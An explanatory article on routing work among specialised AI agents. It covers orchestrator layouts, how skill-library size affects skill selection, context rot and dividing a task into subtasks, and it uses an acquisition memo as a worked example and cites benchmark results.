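# Cross-Domain Tasks and Routing Among Specialised AI Agents

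## What cross-domain tasks, specialists and routers are

A cross-domain task requires skills from two or more distinct fields or tool environments to be done well. For example, a pharmaceutical company may want a memo on whether to buy a small drug company with a single promising compound. Somebody has to read the clinical trial data and judge whether the compound works, and somebody has to code a valuation that turns the odds of approval, expected sales and remaining costs into a price. The small company licenses some patents from a university, so somebody who can read contracts has to check whether those licences remain valid after a change of owner. Then somebody has to write a recommendation that the board can act on. These jobs depend on one another because a royalty clause in a licence or a weak trial result lowers the price.

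Developers now build AI agents for work like this. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results in a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define this loop formally in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$ of all its actions and their results so far. The model maps that history to an action $a_t$, usually a call to a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the pair $(a_t, o_t)$ is added to the history for the next step. For the memo, the history would begin with the request and soon include trial tables, error messages from the valuation code and pages of licence text. When the history outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, the system has to cut some of it.

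One agent could do the whole memo. A generalist is an agent or model meant for every part of a task, while a specialist is an agent that its builders have narrowed to one kind of work, such as checking licences. The licence check is a subtask, a part of the task that has its own objective and can be assigned separately. A skill is a reusable ability to do one kind of work, but in agent software the word also means a packaged set of instructions that an agent can load. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) describes such a package as having a short description, instructions for doing the work and sometimes an external tool. The agent chooses a skill from the description alone.

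A router decides which model or agent receives a task, subtask or step. An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts, follows progress and combines the results, and it usually contains a router. The router is finished once it has sent the licences to a legal specialist, but the orchestrator still has to read the specialist's report, spot the royalty clause and get the figure into the valuation.

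### What makes an agent a specialist

Developers can specialise an agent through its model, its tools or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent can pass work to helpers called subagents. Each subagent is defined in a text file with fields for the model and tools, and the body of the file becomes the system prompt. The sample code reviewer in Anthropic's guide *Create custom subagents* runs on the model Sonnet, has three tools for reading and searching files, and has a prompt about quality, security and best practices. A developer can change any one of these settings without changing the others.

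A legal specialist for the drug-company memo could differ from a generalist in its weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For example, a developer might train a model further on thousands of patent licences. The specialist could also be the same model with different instructions, such as a prompt assigning it the role of licensing lawyer and a checklist of clauses to look for. Or it could have the same model and prompt but different tools or access, such as a login to the seller's confidential documents.

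All three are called specialists, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others. Further training can change what a model is able to do, a prompt draws on abilities the model already has, and access changes which facts the model receives. If the agent with the lawyer's prompt finds more problem clauses than a plain agent, the obvious next experiment is to give the generalist the same checklist. The finding has no bearing on whether training on licences would help. If the agent with the login does better, the documents may account for the entire difference.

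Li calls a team of agents "compilable" if a single agent with a set of skills can reproduce its behaviour, meaning that every input leads to the same probability distribution over outputs. According to Li, this holds if and only if the agents' exchanges can go in sequence without losing information, each agent's output depends only on a history they all share, and all the agents run on the same underlying model. Specialists that differ only in their prompts can meet all three conditions. A separately trained legal model breaks the same-model condition, and an agent with confidential documents that the others never see breaks the shared-history condition. So an experiment in which one agent matches a team of role-playing copies of itself is little evidence against using trained specialists or specialists with private information. Real systems will rarely meet such a strict standard of equivalence,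 but the conditions show when a single agent stops being a sensible substitute for a team.

In practice the three senses are mixed together. The sample code reviewer may differ from the agent that calls it in model, prompt and tools, and it also starts with its own context window, without the main conversation's clutter. If it reviews code better, any of these four differences could be the reason. The model field mostly offers a choice among general-purpose models of different sizes and prices, and sending the licences to a smaller one changes the weights but doesn't produce a legal specialist.

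### How much a router decides at once

A router can assign whole tasks, subtasks or single steps. A whole-task router reads the request for the memo, picks one model and sends it everything. A subtask router can send the licences to one agent and the valuation to another. A step router chooses a model before every call, so it might use a cheap model to open a file and an expensive one to interpret the clause inside it.

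*Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) shows why the first two differ. Arya and Jain had an expensive model and a cheap one each build five web applications alone, then used a language model to label the recurring subtasks and score the work out of ten. Both models scored 7.2 on page markup and styling. On backend logic, the code that runs on the server, the expensive model scored 7.1 and the cheap one 5.2. A whole-task router has to give both subtasks to the same model. (Arya and Jain both list an affiliation with Georgian, an investor in Replit, and the benchmark draws on requests to Replit's platform.) In their system, the expensive model leads and decides during the work what to pass to the cheap one. Each time, it writes a brief with the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the tests that the result must pass. The cheap model starts from that brief, without the history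 of the earlier work.

Step routing requires finer judgement. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into four tiers by cost and capability. It defines the ideal choice at each step as the cheapest tier with a model that can handle the step, given everything that has happened so far. A bad choice may look harmless when the router makes it. For example, a weak model might misread a dosage column early in the memo without visible damage until the valuation comes out wrong fifty steps later. *ORACLE* (2026) observes that one agent task can generate tens to hundreds of model requests and that its outcome emerges only at the end, so a router designed to learn from feedback after each request gets none that bears on the task.

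Trying every combination of models is impractical, because $n$ models and $m$ steps give $n^m$ possible runs, which is more than a million for four tiers and ten steps. Yang and colleagues instead start from a run that succeeded with a strong model. They go through it one step at a time, trying cheaper tiers and keeping a cheaper one only if the whole run still succeeds in no more steps than before. This takes about forty runs instead of a million, but it can miss interactions between steps, so they had a reviewer check a sample of the labels by hand.

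Such interactions also matter for subtasks. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments in which the best model for one role depended on which models filled the other roles. The best planner for the memo may change if a weak coder has to carry out the plan. A router that chooses each model separately can therefore end up with a poor team, even if each choice looks good on its own.

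### Four ways to arrange a team

When several agents share a task, someone has to decide which of them exchange messages. Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts, which together cover most of what developers build.

In the simplest arrangement, each agent works independently and a final step joins their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, that step doesn't compare the outputs, so if the trial reader puts the chance of approval at 30 per cent and the valuation uses 60 per cent, both numbers go into the memo.

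With a central orchestrator, every message passes through one agent, and the workers never contact each other. The orchestrator assigns the parts, reads the results, and can send work out for another round. It can therefore notice the conflict between 30 and 60 per cent. It is also a bottleneck, and if it leaves something out of a handover, the passing of work and information from one agent to another, the next worker doesn't receive it. Claude Code's subagents fit this pattern fairly closely, since each works in a separate context and returns a summary to the main agent.

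Peer discussion has no orchestrator. Every agent can send its findings to every other, and the group debates in rounds until it reaches a consensus. The hybrid layout keeps an orchestrator but lets workers send each other some messages directly, so the legal agent could tell the valuation agent about a royalty itself.

The layouts differ in how many model calls they need. If each of $n$ workers takes up to $k$ steps, independent workers need roughly $nk$ calls. An orchestrator that runs $r$ rounds needs about $rnk$ plus its own calls, and $d$ rounds of peer discussion need about $dnk$. Three workers with ten steps each would make about 30 calls independently, and about 60 over two rounds of either orchestration or discussion. A hybrid team's direct messages add to the total. A fair test has to give a lone agent a comparable amount of compute. When Kim and colleagues tested the layouts this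 way, the results ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task.

Kim and colleagues rightly treat specialisation as a separate design choice from layout, because identical copies of one generalist can fill any of the four layouts. When a team of copies beats a single agent, the gain must come from extra computation or coordination, since the team has no specialists.

### Where the ideas come from

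Dividing work among programs is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a system that interpreted spoken questions about a library of abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes how it combined separate programs called knowledge sources: one proposed syllables, another proposed words, and another tried to parse phrases. Instead of calling one another, the programs posted their guesses, each with a credibility rating, on a shared database called the blackboard. A new guess could trigger any program whose conditions it met. Since far more programs were usually ready than the machine could run, a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the system interpreted 90 per cent of test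 sentences correctly. The scheduler did a job that a step router does now, but it chose by kind of expertise, while many present-day step routers choose by price.

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, replaced the central scheduler in a network of processors with bidding. He wanted to solve the "connection problem" of how a processor with a task finds the most suitable idle processor to do it. A manager announces a task and the conditions a bidder must meet, contractors send bids describing what they can offer, and the manager awards the contract. In Smith's example of a network that maps vehicle traffic, the manager asks for processors with sensors in a certain area, contractors list their positions and sensors in their bids, and the award specifies which sensors to use. Manager and contractor are temporary roles, so a contractor can split its task and become the manager of its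 own subcontractors. Contractors also choose which tasks to bid for. A router that reads a list of descriptions and picks one lacks most of this. Smith did allow a manager that already knew the right processor to skip the bidding and send it a "directed contract", which the processor could still refuse. He thought the protocol best suited to problems that break into relatively independent subtasks, a condition that the drug-company memo meets only in part.

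The word "expert" came separately, from research on neural networks. When one network learns several subtasks at once, learning one can interfere with learning the others. To prevent this, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks, called experts, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), alongside a gating network that gives each expert $i$ a probability $p_i$ for each training case. Earlier designs had blended the experts' outputs $o_i$ and measured the error of the blend against the desired output $d$, as $\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\|^2$. Each expert therefore learned to correct the error left by the others, and many contributed to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on the whole answer, as in $\sum_i p_i \|d - o_i\|^2$, and in their simulations used a refinement of this that gives more weight to whichever expert fits a case best. The experts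 now competed, and each gradually specialised in the cases it handled well.

A mixture of four experts learned to tell four vowels apart faster than a comparable single network, needing 1,124 passes through the data rather than 2,209, but both classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) reports better accuracy on a harder version with ten vowels, where the mixture misclassified 15.1 per cent of sounds from new speakers and the single network 23.3 per cent. The experts' division of work was not set in advance. When the networks received only the sound frequencies, one expert always handled the four vowels that a speaker forms at the front of the mouth.

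Many large language models now contain layers of this kind, and the shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse their experts with specialist agents. The experts in such a mixture-of-experts model are blocks of weights within one model. At each of these layers, a gating layer picks a few experts for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The experts have no instructions, tools or history of their own, and they may not include a legal expert that could take the licence question. A mixture-of-experts model that writes the whole memo by itself is still one generalist agent.

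## Why a task that needs several skills strains one agent

An agent can do three of the four jobs in the drug-company memo well and still produce a bad memo. Each part adds another chance of failure, and the agent has to find the right skill for each one. Material left over from one part also clutters the context for the next, and the agent can follow only one line of work at a time.

### How success rates multiply

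Suppose the agent gets three of the parts right 95 per cent of the time, but the licence check only 60 per cent. If the memo needs all four parts, and success in one is independent of success in the others, the chance of a sound memo is the product of the four rates:

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.51$$

Raising the licence check to 0.90 lifts the product to about 0.77, while making the other three parts perfect would lift it only to 0.60. The simplest argument for specialists is that one good specialist for a weak part can help more than improvements everywhere else. This doesn't apply if the generalist has no weak part, but weak parts are common, and interference between the many environments in a model's training can produce them.

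The parts of a real task are rarely independent. One careless reading can ruin both the licence check and the valuation, and when failures fall on the same memo, more of the other memos come out right. Without the independence assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.45, if no memo contains two failures, to 0.60, if every other failure falls on a memo with a bad licence check. With the licence check at 0.90, the range is 0.75 to 0.90. The two ranges don't overlap, so fixing the weak part still raises the overall rate, although the exact figures calculated under independence no longer hold.

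*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, scoring each task on a set of checkpoints, typically ten to twenty. The paper notes that an agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints has only a 54 per cent chance of passing them all. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9 per cent of the checkpoint credit but completed only 3.8 per cent of the tasks. With a 44 per cent chance at each of 12 independent checkpoints, it would have completed about one task in 20,000, far fewer than it did. Passes and failures evidently cluster, partly because some tasks are easier than others and partly because one mistake can cause several failures.

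In one of their tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company as a customer in an accounting application. It also filled in the contact person's name, so the application created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. Later it opened a balance report, found the expected $55,000 beside both names, and took this as confirmation. It lost 10 of the 33 available points because of the wrong record.

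Multiplying the success rates also leaves out repair, which matters more than independence. An agent can check its result, notice an error and try again. If a part succeeds with probability $p$, the agent notices a fraction $d$ of its failures, and a retry succeeds with probability $s$, the success rate rises to $p + (1-p)ds$. An agent that notices half of its failed licence checks and fixes 60 per cent of those raises its success rate from 0.60 to 0.72 on that part, and from 0.51 to 0.62 on the memo.

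Older models seldom managed this. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on synthetic tasks of varying length. In one task the agent followed a hidden chain, calling a tool at each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models followed two links every time, but at sixteen links none succeeded in more than a third of its attempts. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 0.67 at eight links to 0.27 at sixteen. A constant success rate per link would have given $0.67^2 \approx 0.45$ at sixteen, so the model seems to have become less reliable as the chain went on. Across the long runs in Mittal's experiments, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error. The chain is a harsher test than writing a memo, though, because every link depends on the one before and there are fewer chances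 to catch a mistake.

An agent can also notice an error and fail to fix it. In another task from Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, spotted the mistake on review and opened the bill to correct it, but never checked whether the correction had worked. Forty-one steps later it listed the bill as finished in its notes, and its closing summary gave the right date, but the bill still had the wrong one. The agent earned 80 per cent of the points and failed the task. Retrying does not always help either. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) sorts 105 failures of a baseline agent on Android phone tasks. In 20 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, so $s$ in the formula above was close to zero in those cases.

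### Choosing from a long list of skills

A skill helps only if the agent loads it, and each field a library covers adds descriptions to the list the agent chooses from. Li, who also converted small agent teams into single agents with skills, measured in January 2026 how the length of this list affects the agent's choice.

Li built synthetic libraries of 5 to 200 skills from eight domains, including mathematics, coding and translation. Each test request matched exactly one skill, and the model had only to name it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were right more than 90 per cent of the time with up to about 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time with 200. To these results Li fitted the curve

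$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

where $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a very small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, $\alpha$ is about 0.97, $\kappa$ is 91.8 and $\gamma$ is 1.72. With 20 skills, $(20/91.8)^{1.72}$ is about 0.07, so the predicted accuracy is $0.97/1.07$, or about 90 per cent. With 200 skills the same term is about 3.8, and the accuracy is $0.97/4.8$, or about 20 per cent. Li calls the drop a phase transition, but the curve has no sudden break. It passes through 72 per cent at 50 skills and 45 per cent at 100. The larger model did no better by this measure: its $\kappa$ was 83.5.

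Similar skill descriptions caused much of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Li then kept the total at 20 but paired each skill with a similar one, such as one that computes a sum and one that computes an average. Accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten skills and two similar alternatives for each, GPT-4o scored 70 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 37 per cent. An agent may therefore choose the wrong skill more often from a library with one skill for reviewing patent licences and another for reviewing patent validity than from one with dozens of unrelated skills.

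Li also expected longer instructions to make choosing a skill harder. To test this, Li put each skill's full instructions into the prompt, at about 30, 100 or 300 tokens per skill. The three accuracy curves largely overlapped, so the experiment found no effect of length. However, the instructions came from templates, and instructions that conflict with one another might still interfere.

Accuracy improved when the model chose in two stages, first picking a group and then one of the three skills in it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, GPT-4o-mini rose from about 45 per cent with a single list to about 84 per cent, and GPT-4o from about 63 to 72 per cent. Grouping by subject worked as well as grouping by similarity, as expected, since Li's design made the two kinds of group nearly coincide. The absolute scores probably understate how useful the choices were, because one group contained "Calculate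 Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one of these counted as correct.

Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, only on choosing skills. A working agent chooses skills while doing a task, and it can choose none. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested this with three open-weight models from 2026: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They gave the agents 82 tasks and the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, the share of needed skills that the agents loaded fell from 73.6 to 27.4 per cent. The agents seldom loaded a wrong skill, but the share of runs in which they loaded none rose from 9.3 to 51.6 per cent.

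When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to pick skills from the same crowded library, the models still found 73.9 per cent of the needed ones. So the main problem was choosing skills while doing the task, which Li's experiment could not reveal. Reminding the models to consider skills first helped only partly. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control simulation, but opened only one and failed the task.

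This loss can begin with quite small libraries. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports tests with 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, in which most of the drop had appeared by 10 and little changed after that. In most of the failed runs with larger libraries, the agent again called no skill.

Task success fell less than skill loading did. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three runs fell from 51.6 per cent to 38.6 per cent with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library. The average without any skills was about 29 per cent, so the irrelevant skills removed more than half of the benefit of having skills.

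### What else is in the context

By the time the agent opens the licences, its context also holds trial tables, valuation code and old error messages. Researchers use the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy as a context fills up. The term applies whether the loss comes from the amount of text or from its content, but the difference matters when deciding what to keep out of an agent's context.

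Liu and colleagues tested the effects of the extra text's length and meaning separately on ten of their tasks. With no extra skills, the agents loaded 73.5 per cent of the skills they needed. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, they loaded 18.6 per cent. When meaningless placeholders of about the same length replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and file locations, the figure rose to 63.9 per cent. Most of the harm therefore came from the meaning of the extra text, and length could account for at most the remaining ten points or so. Li similarly found no clear loss at 150 skills when the longest instructions added about 40,000 tokens to the prompt.

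*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) also attributes most of the loss that grows with length to competing statements, in tasks where a model has to find a piece of evidence in a long text. Length may still do some harm by itself. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers hid every distracting token from the model, and performance still fell by at least 7.9 per cent at 30,000 tokens. For the memo, I expect the trial tables to be fairly harmless during the licence check, but an outdated draft of the same licence with a different royalty rate to be dangerous.

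*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) examines four flagship models on three benchmarks. As their contexts grew during long searches, the models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before the context window was full. A large window therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep searching. The study also compares seven ways of managing the context, and finds that they help by reducing its peak length and steering the model back to exploring. Some of the apparent benefit of a cleaner context therefore comes from more searching.

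Shortening the history can also make performance worse. Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one that carried forward the current state. Each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and by about half with the shortened one. A third version put all the operations into a single message, and success declined about as fast as with the full history. The number of dependent operations seems to have mattered more here than the length of the text or the number of turns.

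Models differ in how well they handle long contexts. *FronTalk* (2026) covers conversations about web development that can exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed relatively well at this length, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined sharply in later turns and improved when the researchers limited its context, even to 10,000 tokens. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the model and on what it removes. Handing a task to a specialist with a fresh context is a severe form of trimming, so it also risks removing information the specialist needs.

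A crowded context sometimes accounts for only a small share of the problem. Among the 105 Android failures in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, only 12 involved context management, and in ten of those the agent lost track of steps it had completed. In 31 cases the agent misread the screen or acted on the wrong element, which a separate context would not have prevented.

### One line of work at a time

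A lone agent has to finish reading the trial data before it can start on the licences, or switch back and forth between them. Several agents could do both at once. A lone agent takes as long as all the parts added together. If the parts don't depend on one another, a team takes only as long as the slowest part, plus the time to join the results.

An agent that works in sequence also rereads its whole history before each new step. If each step adds $c$ tokens to the history, the agent processes roughly $cT^2/2$ tokens of history over $T$ steps. Three agents with separate histories that take $T/3$ steps each process about $cT^2/6$ in total, a third as much. Handovers and repeated instructions offset some of this reduction, and it isn't available for parts of the task that need the whole history.

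A single run also commits the agent to one path. If it decides early that the best comparison for the drug is an older treatment for the same disease, it may never look at the newer rival that matters more to the price. Direct measurements of this are scarce, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments that run several attempts at the same task. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* reports that filtering parallel attempts by how the model behaved in each improved performance by 2.6 to 4.9 per cent across three ways of combining answers. Shi and colleagues let four models try each task three times, and the best of the three attempts beat a single attempt by about eight points on their checkpoint score.

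Neither gain involves specialists. Shi and colleagues' figure is also optimistic, because it scores the agent on its best attempt, and somebody writing a real memo would first have to work out which attempt was best.

### More skills or just more steps?

Benchmarks that span several applications combine these strains. The newest scores come from *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026). Its 300 tasks comprise 48 for each of six platforms and 12 workflows that cross from an Android phone to a Windows or Linux desktop and back. Typically, the agent in a workflow edits a file on the phone, moves it to the desktop, builds a document or spreadsheet there and returns the results to the phone. A program then checks what the agent actually produced. People needed an average of 67.5 steps for the tasks. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of people and the three best models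 tested.

| | Windows | Linux | Android | Web | macOS | iOS | Cross-platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.4 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.5 | 85.4 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.3 | 95.8 | 66.7 | 81.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 | 50.0 |

On tasks that cross platforms, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, matched people at 83.3 per cent. The other two scored lower, but about as low as we would expect if they had to succeed separately on each half of the task. Multiplying a model's Android success rate by its average rate on Windows and Linux gives 60 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 51 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, close to their actual scores. The same calculation gives 60 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, well below its actual score. This is a rough check, since the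 phone half of a cross-platform task is not the same as a full Android task, and a single workflow changes a score by 8.3 points. Still, the scores give little reason to think that crossing platforms adds difficulty beyond the need to get both halves right.

Shen and colleagues describe work across applications as harder than work in one. Agents often finished an intermediate step that looked right but left out a calendar event or a follow-up message, or they lost information they had copied from one application to another. By default, the agents saw only the current screen and their three most recent steps, so some of these lapses may come from too little context rather than too much.

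Other benchmarks report steeper declines as tasks grow broader. In *T1-Bench* (2026), pass rates drop as a task involves more domains, especially at four or more. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), none of the five baseline agents completed any task that combined an Android phone, a Linux computer and smart-home devices. But each extra domain in *T1-Bench* also brings more tools and context switching, and *DevicesWorld* warns against blaming coordination alone, because some agents failed at ordinary operations on a single device.

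Length is hard to separate from breadth in the same way. Shi and colleagues found that scores fell as tasks involved more applications, up to three. Scores also fell from about 53 per cent on the simplest tasks to under 20 per cent on the longest, and from 65 per cent on tasks with at most six checkpoints to 27 per cent on those with at least 18. Tasks with more applications tended to be longer and have more checkpoints, so these figures don't show how much each factor lowered scores. Every model also passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones, which suggests that length lowers scores, although later checkpoints may depend more on earlier work.

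Some of the best evidence against a separate effect of breadth comes from Liu and colleagues, who grouped tasks by the number of skills needed. With no irrelevant skills in the library, agents solved 53.8 per cent of tasks that needed one skill, 52.8 per cent of those that needed two or three, and 46.7 per cent of those that needed four or more. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the figures were 38.5, 37.0 and 41.7 per cent. Agents loaded a smaller share of the needed skills when a task called for more of them, but this barely affected how many tasks they solved. The study could have missed a modest effect, because only 20 tasks needed four or more skills and two skills can belong to the same field.

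On balance, failures clearly increase with task length. The number of skills seems to matter mostly because it brings more steps, more tools and a greater chance that the agent is weak at some part of the task. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of steps fixed and vary only the number of skills.

### What stronger models have eased

Agents have improved most clearly on long tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.67 at eight links in Mittal's chain, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.95 per step. At that rate, an agent would finish a 67-step task about 3 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved two thirds of Shen and colleagues' tasks, which would require a success rate of about 0.994 per step if it took as many steps as people did and never corrected an error. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, and the newer agents surely do correct some errors. But an agent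 that succeeds this often on tasks this long largely avoids the collapse that Mittal measured at sixteen steps.

Stronger models have also become better at completing tasks without the relevant skills, though not at loading them. Liu and colleagues tested three proprietary models from early 2026 on a subset of 37 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81.3 to 30.9 per cent, but its task success fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 loaded more of the needed skills, 49.3 per cent, but its success fell from 54.1 to 43.2 per cent. A capable model can probably build a standard valuation without a valuation skill, but it needs the skill if the discount rate a company uses appears only in the skill's instructions.

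Even the newest models still have weak areas. In Shen and colleagues' tests on six platforms, Claude Opus 5.5's success rates range from 42 per cent on iOS to 85 per cent on Linux, while people's stay between 73 and 80 per cent. If success on one platform were independent of success on the other, the model would complete a task that needed both iOS and Linux about 36 per cent of the time. Handing the iOS half to a specialist as good as the people in the study would raise that to 64 per cent, if nothing went wrong in the handover.

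## Dividing a task and describing what each part needs

An orchestrator can hand a weak part to a specialist only if it knows where that part begins and ends. It also has to find out what the available agents can do, which is harder because their owners write most of the descriptions.

### The divided memo

Dividing a task starts with a goal that somebody can check. A planner can infer few of the parts from "look into the drug company", but most of them from "recommend whether to buy, and the highest price to pay, with a source for every figure". The planner lists the parts and records which results each one needs before it can start. Then it specifies each part's input, output and test of success.

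The memo involves four jobs, but it is useful to split the valuation in two. A coder can write the valuation program using only the sales forecasts and remaining costs, leaving blanks for the chance of approval and the royalties, which are needed only to calculate the final price.

| Part | Input | Output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reading | Trial reports and statistical plans | Chance of approval, with a range and reasons | A second reader can recompute the main result |
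| Licence check | Licences and proposed terms of sale | Whether each licence survives the sale, and the royalties due | Every patent on the compound appears, with clause numbers |
| Valuation program | Sales forecasts and remaining costs | A program with blanks for approval and royalties | It gives the right price in a simple case worked by hand |
| Price | Results of the three parts above | A price range | The price falls if royalties rise or approval becomes less likely |
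| Recommendation | Trial reading, licence check and price | The memo | Every figure matches the result it came from |

The dependency graph has an arrow from each result to the part that needs it. (The recommendation also uses the trial reading and the licence check directly.)

```
Trial reading ──────┐
Licence check ──────┼──> Price ──> Recommendation
Valuation program ──┘
```

No arrow connects the first three parts, so three agents can work on them at once. The price has to wait for all three, and the recommendation has to wait for the price. If part $i$ takes time $t_i$, its earliest finishing time is

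$$F_i = t_i + \max_j F_j$$

where $j$ runs over the parts whose results it needs. Suppose the five parts take 40, 30, 50, 10 and 20 minutes, in the order of the table. One agent needs 150 minutes. Three agents need 80, because the program, the price and the recommendation form the longest chain. With the valuation left in one piece of 60 minutes, the chain through the trial reading would take 120. More agents can't shorten an 80-minute chain, but a faster coder can, until the trial reading becomes the bottleneck at 70.

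A careless output description can spoil the result even if every agent does its part correctly. The university might charge 4 per cent on the first $500 million of annual sales and 8 per cent above that. If the planner asks for "the royalty rate", the legal agent has to pick one number, and the price comes out wrong. The planner can ask for the full schedule instead, but only if it knows that royalties often have tiers. So dividing a task well takes some knowledge of every field in it, which is a problem if the task was divided because no single agent had that knowledge.

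Some subtasks depend on each other, so the dependency graph has a cycle. For example, the buyer may be able to keep a licence by restructuring the deal, but the best structure may depend on the price. The licence check and the pricing then each need the other's result. The planner can give both to one agent, or run them in repeated rounds, starting from a guess.

### Fixed and revised plans

A planner can draw the whole graph at the start or decide on parts as results arrive. With a fixed plan, a person can review the division before any work begins, the cost is fairly predictable, and independent parts can run in parallel. But a fixed plan causes problems when a result changes the task. If the legal agent finds that the university can end a licence when the company changes hands, the memo needs a new part on obtaining consent. An agent following the original plan would still price the drug,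 even though the buyer might have no right to sell it.

The opposite extreme is to plan one part at a time. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a planner reads the goal and a running summary, then either proposes the next subtask or declares the task complete. The planner can revise its approach after every result, but no subtasks run in parallel, and each one requires another planning call.

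For the memo, a sensible compromise is to keep the graph and revise it only when a part fails its test or a result contradicts an assumption. The graph then also shows which parts to redo. For example, correcting the royalty affects the price and the recommendation, but not the trial reading or the program.

### How finely to cut

Cutting the work into $k$ equal parts with separate histories reduces the rereading from about $cT^2/2$ tokens to $cT^2/2k$, where $c$ is again the number of tokens added at each of $T$ steps. But every part also needs planning, a brief and a summary, which cost perhaps $h$ tokens. The total is

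$$C(k) = \frac{cT^2}{2k} + kh$$

and it is lowest at $k = T\sqrt{c/2h}$. With 60 steps, 1,000 tokens per step and an overhead of 50,000 tokens per part, the cheapest division has six parts and costs 600,000 tokens. The undivided task costs 1.8 million, and a division into thirty parts costs nearly as much, about 1.56 million.

Dividing a task into many small parts also makes it more likely that information will be lost. Suppose each handover has a 98 per cent chance of passing on everything the next part needs. A chain of six parts has five handovers and keeps everything about 90 per cent of the time, while a chain of thirty parts keeps everything about 56 per cent of the time.

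Dividing a task too coarsely brings back the problems of using a single agent. If one part covers both the licences and the price, its agent has to be good at both law and finance, and an orchestrator that sees only the final price can't tell which half went wrong. It works well to divide a task where a lot of work produces a short result. For example, the agent checking the licences may read 200 pages and pass on one page. Separating the discount rate from the cash flows would save little work, because the agent setting the rate has to understand most of the valuation.

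Dividing a task further doesn't reliably give better answers either. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared routers that pick one model for a question with routers that split the question and consult models over several rounds. The extra rounds often added cost and redundant information, and whether they helped depended on how capable the model splitting the question was. But the benchmark consists largely of single questions, which have less to divide than a memo.

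### An experiment with subtasks

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues compared their subtask agent with an undivided agent that works through each task in one loop with one growing history. In the subtask agent, a planner proposes each subtask, an executor carries it out, and a summariser condenses the result for the next round. The same model fills all three roles, so the experiment involves no specialists.

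Both agents could also learn from experience. The undivided agent stored one skill after each task, and the subtask agent stored one after each subtask. Each skill had a short description and a body, either a plain-text note or a Python function. Before starting a new task or subtask, the agent retrieved up to five skills whose descriptions matched it most closely. The researchers ran 11 models on 809 tasks from three benchmarks: *AppWorld* (nine simulated apps), *OfficeBench* (office documents) and *KramaBench* (data science). The table gives average success rates in per cent.

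| | No stored skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask agent | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

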